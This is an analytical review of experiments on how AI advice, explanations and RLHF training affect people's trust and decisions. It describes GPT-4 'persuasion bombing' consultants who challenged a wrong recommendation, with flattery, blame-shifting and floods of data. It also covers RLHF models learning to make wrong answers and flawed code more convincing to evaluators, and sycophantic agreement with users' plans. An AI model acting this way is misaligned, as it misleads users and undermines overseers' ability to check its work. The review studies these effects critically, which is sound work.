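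A friendly, conversational tone also makes an answer seem more credible. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational replies more credible, even when the information was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the assistant, and nobody had to decide on a treatment, so the effect on choices could be smaller.

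The same experiment tested ways to encourage checking. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence backed the reply. Using it was optional for some and compulsory for others. A final group had neither the icon nor the button. Nearly half of the people with a choice used the button. Trust in the system fell only among those who clicked, and the warning icon alone did not lower it.

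Nearly half is higher than the rate in Kim and colleagues' study, where participants opened a link in 26% of cases. The gap is smaller if both rates are measured per person, since 39% of Kim's participants opened at least one link. Using a button to check a single health claim also takes less work than reading several web pages. But in both studies, most people with a choice didn't check, so a design that relies on voluntary checking will leave many of them unprotected.

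### Longer answers and arguments on both sides

An explanation gives reasons but also makes an answer longer, and the Theta experiment cannot separate the two effects. Psychologists have found that people tend to favour longer and more detailed explanations, and training on human approval can pass that preference on to models. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models when they see the models' default explanations (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

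Their own experiment included a long and a short version of the same reasoning. They showed 125 high-school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, but the participants knew enough to follow an explanation. An AI system had answered half the problems correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

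Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of support. The reasoning trace in the table is the working a model writes before its final answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
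| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw the full trace accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw the summary. This is consistent with length itself being persuasive, though the trace also differs from its summary in style and detail.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments create "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures only weakly support this. False trust was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation, 43.9% with one-sided arguments, and lowest (40.9%) with arguments for and against. People did accept more of the wrong answers when shown one-sided arguments than when shown no explanation, but only by about 4 points. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong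 answers, so a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. Showing arguments on both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, more often than any other kind of support. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, so it didn't show how the first model had reached its answer. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found a full trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (56% compared with 67%).

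Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared explanations with extracts from the original source. Their 162 participants checked 15 facts that an AI system had drawn from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the facts with plausible errors. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a standard keyword search matched most closely to the AI's answer, and a third saw an explanation by a language model.

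Overall accuracy hardly differed: 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the retrieved paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, a spread that could be chance. But the people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right. The published averages make it possible to work out roughly what happened to right and wrong answers separately:

| Support | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Time per correct judgement |
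|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

People given explanations missed most of the errors, but their overall score didn't show this because they accepted nearly all the right answers. People given retrieved paragraphs instead rejected more of the right answers. The paragraphs would probably be better for a medical database, where an undetected error could do lasting harm. Someone sorting facts of little consequence might prefer the explanations because they are faster.

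Two design choices probably made the explanations look worse than they need to be. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received, although it sometimes flagged wrong answers anyway. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, which would have encouraged people to trust the explanation. Explanations from a model instructed to look for mistakes might do better. The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as where a study took place. The explanations reduced accuracy on lists and summaries, where checking means combining information from different parts of the article.

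### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

People who don't know enough to make a decision can put it off, ask someone else or admit they don't know. The experiments so far didn't allow any of these, so they could not show whether AI advice discourages them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people the option of not answering. In five experiments, participants were asked the same six questions about films, and some had access to an AI system that was almost always wrong.

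The researchers asked about small visual details that people rarely describe in writing, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle that a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. Language models learn mostly from text, so they often invent such details. The AI system, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong. In most studies of reliance, a fall in "I don't know" answers could mean that people had learned something from a reliable adviser, which is sensible. This design removes that ambiguity because people had almost nothing to learn from the AI.

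In experiment 1a, people could ask the live model the questions. From experiment 1b onwards, they saw the model's stored replies, because the live system had failed to respond about 10% of the time. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In experiment 4, the AI's reply appeared automatically.

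| Experiment | People | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Right answers, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
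| | | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

When no money was at stake, the share of right answers across experiments 2 to 4 fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right, rather than only using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Wrong answers rose even more. In experiment 3, again with no money at stake, they went from about 40% of all responses to about 87%. People also became much more confident with the AI. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, the average without money at stake rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100.

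We can calculate the value of the AI's advice from the payments, using the formula at the start of this report. In experiment 3, anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing. People without AI lost about half a cent per question on average, because they gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. People with AI lost about 6 cents, so access to the advice was worth about −5.5 cents per question, or −33 cents over all six, in a study with a basic fee of 30 pence.

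Money made people more careful. In experiment 3, they asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it was not, and they got more questions right when it was. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Money slightly raised the number of such answers with or without AI, and the large gap between people with AI and people without it remained. The stakes were tiny, however, and larger ones might have narrowed the gap.

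The choice of questions also means that the 9% accuracy is not an estimate of how people do with a leading chatbot. When the researchers tried the same questions on ChatGPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but were frequently right about the rest. Scoring may have exaggerated the drop on that question too, because someone who guessed "a car" unaided got credit, while someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" presumably did not.

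The experiments also don't show what happens when the adviser is usually right. People might say "I don't know" just as rarely, but that would often be an improvement because they would have learned the correct answer. They would still need some way to recognise the questions the adviser gets wrong. People have few clues when the questions are film trivia, but a patient or a manager may have other evidence to compare with the advice and stronger reasons to hesitate.

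### Why some advice changes decisions and some does not

The film experiments suggest that people give AI advice a great deal of weight, whereas earlier research found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards an adviser's. Experiments with money at stake have found mixed results on when AI advice changes what people do.

Many researchers have worried about *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human advisers over machines. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso asks whether this preference affects how much people follow the advice they get. Musso and Kappes (2023) describe two experiments at what is now City St George's, University of London, with 138 and 578 people. Participants said which kind of adviser they preferred, then played 26 or 32 rounds of an investment game for real money, with advice from either an AI or a human.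 AI advice influenced participants who preferred human advisers as much as it influenced the others.

In another investment experiment, researchers at the University of Bayreuth (2026) paid people more for better choices between investment providers, one of which was always cheaper overall. People chose alone or with advice from a chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human adviser, and the advice was either correct or biased. Correct AI advice improved choices considerably. But when a chatbot promoted the worse of two funds that tracked the same index, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

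*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect on donations. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and others decided alone. People rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy than the human ones, by 0.92 standard deviations, and found the AI advice more convincing. The AI advisers wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers.

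Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range for the AI's effect, compared with no advice, from a £10 fall in donations to a £1 rise. The averages may also hide changes in both directions, and a few people changed their planned donation by more than £50 after the conversation.

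The investment game and the donation study both found that AI advice had about as much influence as human advice, but they differ on whether advice moved people at all. Neither study supports using stated trust to predict influence. AI advice swayed investors who would rather have had a human adviser, and donors who trusted the AI more gave about the same as everyone else.

The tasks differ in ways that could explain this. A film question has a right answer that most participants did not know, so any confident reply could persuade them. Investors also have a definite goal, a higher return, and an adviser might know how to reach it. How much to give to charity depends mostly on the donor's values. The donors who received advice had named an amount before the conversation, and that amount strongly predicted what they finally gave.

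The AI advisers in the donation study were also more likely than the human advisers to approve, explicitly or implicitly, of what the person planned to do (87% of conversations, compared with 47%), and they never challenged a plan outright. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to the same model, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it suggested an average of £36.70, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90. The model had adapted its advice to the people it was talking to, and advice that agrees with a plan gives people no reason to change it.

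The Bayreuth researchers, by contrast, could make their chatbot promote the worse fund. Giving the donation chatbot a fixed amount to argue for would show whether donors are harder to influence than investors or the AI in this study just didn't try to change their minds.

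## Consultants whose wrong recommendations read better

Most participants in those experiments were answering questions outside their own field, with little to gain or lose. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied professionals doing their usual kind of work. The 758 participants were management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), an international firm. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, the most capable model available when the experiment ran in 2023. *Organization Science* published the results in March 2026.

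Each consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly divided the consultants into three groups. One worked without AI, one used GPT-4, and one used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to write instructions for it. The consultants had reason to try hard, because honest effort earned them a credit towards their annual bonus unless they were in the bottom 5%, and BCG told supervisors who the top 20% were.

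### Designing a shoe

About half of the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. In answering 18 questions, they had to write things such as ten product ideas, a prototype description, a marketing slogan and a press release. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also had the training averaged 5.9. Consultants with GPT-4 also answered about 12% more of the questions and worked about 25% faster.

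Weaker consultants seemed to gain the most. Harvard Business School's research summary, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), reports that scores rose 31% among consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task and 11% among those in the top half. But these figures compare consultants with their own earlier scores, and some who were in the bottom half only because of a bad day would probably have improved without AI.

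Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where it makes their work worse. They call it jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides, even within the same job. Consultants who know their work well may therefore still not know when to trust the AI. The researchers registered their design and main analyses in advance, but the registration didn't mention the frontier. Their evidence that AI makes work worse on some tasks comes from a single task, which they gave to the other half of the consultants.

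### Choosing a brand

The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children, on which single brand to invest in to increase revenue. They received a spreadsheet of financial figures for each brand and interviews with company insiders. They wrote a note of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, supported the choice with figures or quotations, and suggested ways to improve the brand. The working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) reproduces the instructions.

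The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed what its figures meant. As an invented example, the figures might show that one brand was growing fastest, while a manager told an interviewer that most of the growth came from a one-time order. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions, the figures and the interviews. According to Harvard Business School, GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews.

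BCG consultants marked each recommendation as right or wrong. Business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part also scored the surface quality of the notes from 1 to 10, based on how clear, coherent and persuasive they were. They followed a written rubric, and the researchers did not tell them which brand was right.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
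| Average time taken | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Average coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Coherence of right recommendations | 5.95 | about 6.7 | about 7.4 |
| Coherence of wrong recommendations | 5.33 | about 7.1 | about 6.8 |

Consultants with GPT-4 were less likely to be right than those without AI, by 14 percentage points without the training and 24.5 with it. The plausible ranges are wide, roughly 4 to 24 points and 14 to 35 points, but both exclude zero. Of the 244 consultants with GPT-4, 85 chose the wrong brand. If they had done as well as the group without AI, about 38 would have chosen wrongly, so GPT-4 probably accounts for about 47 of the errors. The other 159 consultants chose the right brand, so they must have rejected GPT-4's first answer, guided it to a better one or worked out the case themselves.

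Consultants who were trained to use GPT-4 were right less often than those who used it without training, although that difference could be due to chance. They also finished almost five minutes sooner. The training may have made them more confident in the tool without making them better at checking its answers, but the experiment can't confirm this.

Using GPT-4 reduced the time consultants spent on the task by 18%, or by 30% for those who received the training. They had no incentive to finish early, because BCG evaluates the quality of work delivered by the deadline and not the hours it took, so they could have used the time they saved to reread the interviews.

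In the trained group, each note took 11.5 minutes less but was 24.5 percentage points more likely to be wrong. If we ignore the better writing, the time saved is worth it only if a wrong recommendation does less harm than losing 11.5 / 0.245 = 47 minutes of a consultant's time. For GPT-4 without the training, the figure is 49 minutes. A real company that invested in the wrong brand would lose far more than that.

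### When a manager picks the better-written note

Consultants were correct less often with GPT-4 than without AI, but their recommendations scored higher for coherence. The scores were 17.9% higher with GPT-4 alone and 25.1% higher with GPT-4 and the training. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, above the 5.95 average for correct recommendations written without it.

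The figure of 7 is approximate and comes from adding the estimated effect of GPT-4 on wrong recommendations to the average score of wrong recommendations written without AI. The estimates adjust for differences between consultants, such as their score on the baseline task, so they don't exactly match the raw averages. They are also imprecise, because only 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand. As a check, combining the approximate scores for right and wrong recommendations gives 6.8 for the GPT-4 group and 7.2 for the trained group, close to their actual averages of 6.9 and 7.3.

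Suppose a manager receives two notes about Kleding, one from a consultant who worked without AI and one from a consultant who used GPT-4 after the training. The manager doesn't know which is which, has no time to study the case, and follows the note that seems more coherent. The published statistics imply that the note written with GPT-4 would score higher in about 71% of such pairs. The table shows how often the manager would choose the right brand, assuming for now that right and wrong notes from the same group are equally coherent.

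| Which notes are right | Share of pairs | Pairs in which the manager picks the right brand |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Only the one written without AI | 33.8% | 9.9% |
| Only the one written with GPT-4 | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Neither | 6.2% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **67.2%** |

The manager would be right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for tossing a coin and 84.5% for always following the consultant without AI. The estimates suggest that, in these two groups, right notes are slightly more coherent than wrong ones from the same group. If so, the manager would be right about 71% of the time, still no better than the coin. With notes from consultants who used GPT-4 without the training, the manager would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the coin.

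Coherence misleads this manager because it mainly reflects whether a consultant used GPT-4. If every consultant used GPT-4, coherence would no longer draw the manager towards the less accurate group, but it would still be little help in telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Across both GPT-4 groups, right recommendations scored about 7.0 for coherence and wrong ones about 6.9.

A manager who read the interviews would be much better able to judge a recommendation. The consultants without AI read the material, solved the case and wrote the note in less than 40 minutes, and most of them got it right. The coherence scores are a warning mainly for reviewers who don't check the evidence behind a recommendation.

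### Whether the graders were fooled

Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that their graders were not systematically fooled by AI-generated text. They hired students of product and industrial design who had experience with footwear to grade the work again, without telling them who had used AI. Across the full set of 18 questions, these experts scored the work 36% higher when it was done with GPT-4 and 39% higher when it was done with GPT-4 and the training, compared with 30% and 34% from the business students. The researchers also checked whether spelling and grammar explained the original result, and found they made almost no difference.

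All of this evidence comes from the shoe task, where people who know about shoes also liked the answers. That makes it less likely that the original graders were just impressed by business language. But the task has no right answer to compare with the grades, and nobody made or sold the shoes.

When the experts rated the creativity of each shoe idea separately, the advantage of GPT-4 fell to 12%, or 14% with the training. Part of the larger advantage on the full set of questions may have come from how consultants explained and organised their ideas, or GPT-4 may have helped more with the other questions, such as writing a press release.

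On the brand task, the graders scored coherence, as instructed, and a wrong recommendation can be coherent. The researchers did not ask them which recommendations they would follow, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have taken coherence as a sign that the recommended brand was right.

The different measures also affect where the frontier seems to lie. If the researchers had collected only graders' opinions on the brand task, as they did on the shoe task, GPT-4 would have appeared to help with both. They could detect the harm only because the brand task had a right answer. A company that judges AI-assisted work by how it reads could miss the same kind of harm.

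### A case designed to defeat GPT-4

The researchers tested and revised the brand case several times before the experiment to make sure GPT-4 would struggle with it. The fall in accuracy therefore shows what can happen when a model is wrong on a task that looks suitable for it. Estimating how often AI misleads consultants in their normal work would require a representative sample of tasks.

The result is also specific to the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. Today's models are much better at combining figures with text, and one of them might well notice what the interviews reveal about the spreadsheet. Trusting the AI, which hurt consultants in 2023, would then probably help them do better than the group without AI, 84.5% of whom were right.

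Repeating the experiment with the same case would show whether a newer model can solve it. Testing how consultants respond when the newer model is wrong would require a new case that the model gets wrong, again with a group working without AI.

### What happened when consultants challenged the answer

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, a team that includes four of the original researchers, studied the conversations of 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers on the brand task. As Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, these consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its answers, or pointed out inconsistencies. GPT-4 usually responded with more arguments for its original recommendation. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

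Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants in the study at 244, the same number that had GPT-4 for the brand task. If the 72 were the only ones who challenged GPT-4, about seven in ten never did. Walsh reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts, or messages typed by users. That total probably covers all 244 consultants, at about 18 prompts each, because 72 people would have had to send about 60 each in roughly half an hour.

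Walsh describes three stages in how GPT-4 responded to challenges. When a consultant first challenged its answer, GPT-4 added statistics and other support for its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises to be thorough and open, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies combined more kinds of tactics, and the conversation became more like a sales pitch than a joint analysis.

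The researchers sorted the tactics using Aristotle's three kinds of persuasion:

| Kind of appeal | What GPT-4's replies did |
|---|---|
| Credibility (*ethos*) | Apologised for errors but treated them as minor, displayed calculations, or blamed the user: "it seems you did not provide any financial data" |
| Logic (*logos*) | Compared figures, gave numbers that looked precise, and reframed the analysis to support the same conclusion |
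| Emotion (*pathos*) | Repeated the user's own wording, agreed with them ("You are correct in your assessment"), and used "we" as if the two were partners |

Adding information is probably the hardest tactic to resist, because it looks like an answer to the question. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of unrequested data and analysis that could overwhelm users' own judgement. On the brand task, a consultant who asked "Are you sure?" could receive further accurate figures from the spreadsheet and still learn nothing about the error, which came from overlooking the interviews.

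Later experiments suggest that large amounts of information persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the human experts had researched the issue and could earn a £1,000 bonus. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts matched an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length.

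In one of these experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to seek real donations to Save the Children, and it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The chatbot in the previous section's donation study mostly agreed with people's plans and had no clear effect on what they gave. The fundraising result suggests that AI can influence donations when its task is to persuade. The BCG consultants, by contrast, had asked GPT-4 for help with an analysis and had the evidence in front of them.

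### How far the study of 72 consultants goes

The conversations show what GPT-4 wrote, but they are weaker evidence that its tactics changed anyone's mind. Consultants chose whether and how hard to challenge it, and those who pushed hardest may have been the most sceptical or the most confused. To measure the effect of the tactics, researchers would need to randomly assign some consultants to get emotional or data-heavy replies and others to get plain ones, and compare their recommendations.

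The case was also designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, which makes every defence of its answer look like manipulation. If GPT-4 had been right, some of the same replies would have been useful explanations. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, similarly objects that a model told to validate its answer responds much as a person would. He also calls GPT-4 dated and doubts that the case has a correct answer. The evidence is against him on that last point, since 109 of the 129 consultants without AI chose the same brand. Still, "correct" means the answer that the case's designers intended, and no real company has tested it.

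When a model keeps its answer after being challenged, this helps someone checking the answer only if the model keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and, when challenged, keeps 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. The chance that an answer is right rises only from 70% to about 72% if the model keeps it. A study of one task on which the model is wrong can't provide these percentages, because it shows only how the model defends a wrong answer.

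Other models may instead give in when challenged. *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona, 2026) reports that the seven models tested gave way when users pressed them with misinformation. A user who challenges such a model may talk it out of a right answer. Stubborn and compliant models need different safeguards, but with either kind, the reply to a challenge is poor evidence of whether the original answer was right.

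The conversations can't show why GPT-4 responded as it did. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that such systems are designed for "adoption and stickiness". Training that rewards convincing answers is one possible cause.

### The proposed remedies

For individuals, the researchers recommend learning to recognise the tactics, checking facts outside the chat, and asking the model for neutral, academic replies. For organisations, they recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first system's output and raise counterarguments. These would run all the time, so the organisation would not depend on employees deciding to ask questions.

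The BCG experiment didn't test these remedies. The closest thing it tested was training on how to use GPT-4, and the consultants who received it did worst. That training wasn't designed to help people resist persuasion, so a course on the tactics might work better, but a company would have reason to test one first. Asking for a neutral tone might reduce the appeals to emotion, and the experiments on conversational style suggest it could make false claims less credible, but it would not add the missing information from the interviews.

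The evidence most directly supports checking outside the chat, because the consultants without AI had only the original material and were right most often. A judge agent would need that material too. If it saw only the finished note, it would be in the same position as the graders, who scored wrong recommendations about 7 out of 10. If it used the same model as the first system, it might also miss the same point in the interviews.

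A simpler option would be for consultants to read the interviews and write down their choice of brand before they open the chat. GPT-4 could then help them write the note, since it clearly improved the writing, and any disagreement between its choice of brand and theirs would be easy to see. The experiment didn't test this either, and a consultant who had chosen correctly might still give in after a long series of confident replies.

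## Training models on human approval

GPT-4's persuasive defences of a wrong recommendation may come partly from how developers train chatbots. *Training on human approval*, which researchers usually call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), means adjusting a model to produce answers people prefer. It can make answers clearer and more tactful, qualities that can't be checked against an answer key, but it rewards any answer raters like, including one with errors they fail to notice.

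### How choices become a reward

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. First, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, often by showing raters two answers to the same question and asking which is better.

Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a number, r, and the gap between two numbers determines how likely raters are to prefer one answer to the other:

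P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that a rater will choose one answer over another is 50% if their rewards are equal and 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the original model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The training program then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step needs no human raters, so developers can run it on far more answers than they could pay people to judge.

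Suppose raters compare a polished wrong answer with a plain right one. They catch the error and choose the right answer 40% of the time, and they choose the wrong answer the other 60%. The reward model fits these choices by giving the wrong answer a reward ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the right one.

Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually include a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). If the model was equally likely to write either answer at first and β is 0.1, the odds of the polished wrong answer become about 58 to 1. The model then gives that answer 98% of the time, even though raters chose the other one 40% of the time.

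In this example, better raters help only if they catch the error more than half the time. If raters caught it 40% of the time instead of 10%, the trained model would still nearly always give the wrong answer. Raising the detection rate from 40% to 60% would increase the model's share of right answers from 2% to 98%. Real training is messier because a reward model generalises from many questions, but the example shows why errors that most raters miss are especially dangerous.

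Developers can also try to correct the raters' choices. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on two public collections of human preferences, then reversing the choices that conflicted with the model's scores, which were 25% of one collection and 20% of the other. Models trained on the altered choices improved more. This method probably removes careless mistakes, but it could make the data worse when most raters miss the same error. In the example above, the raters who caught the error are the minority, so the method could reverse their choices to match the majority's.

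### An experiment with readers and programmers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two small models, one for reading comprehension and one for programming, and had people judge each model's work from before and after the training.

The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. The model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read all of it.

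In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem. They could run it on their own test cases. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all the official tests, an average of 34 per problem. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests, because evaluators in a pilot had typically tried two or three simple tests.

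| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

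Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. In the first setting, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

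Evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions with both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs the trained model wrote (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often contradictory or relied on invented evidence that had little to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Training therefore removed a warning sign, since people in the Theta experiment were less likely to accept wrong answers with contradictory explanations.

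The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed those. In one case, a program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but was laid out clearly enough for the evaluator to find the error.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs automatically from the model's internal activity. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained on human approval.

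### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training program for the reading task cut each passage to about a tenth of the average passage length. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage.

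The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to identify correct answers, so training could reward little except plausible arguments. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The researchers then reran the Chatbot Arena setting with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and step-by-step reasoning but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. Most of the improvement therefore depended on access to the evidence.

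Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people without time to check a long article. Many real raters judge claims they can't check. But the original paper presented its method as standard practice without mentioning either restriction, and its reading results now apply to a narrower case, where the reward hardly depends on the truth.

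Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so their rerun can't show whether people found the remaining 28% of wrong answers more convincing than before. They also didn't rerun the programming task. They found that the training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and that a length limit may have encouraged dense code, but said they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result. That result also rests on only ten students, and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

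*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern using other measures. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In one of the paper's tests, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements also became more common. That test measured the wording of responses, which may not have led people to make worse decisions.

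### More time and better raters

Neither Wen and colleagues nor their critics compared evaluators with different amounts of time or skill, so it is unclear whether giving evaluators ten minutes with a passage, or using subject experts, would have closed the gap between approval and correctness.

One of the rewards for the reading task came from raters who had no time limit, and evaluators still accepted many more wrong answers after training. But those raters hadn't seen the whole passage, and extra time does little to help a rater who lacks the evidence. Rereading a polished note about Kleding, for example, would not reveal what was in the interviews.

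In a separate test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct. For the reading task, panels of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers, so using this reward was close to training on careful, well-informed raters. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards.

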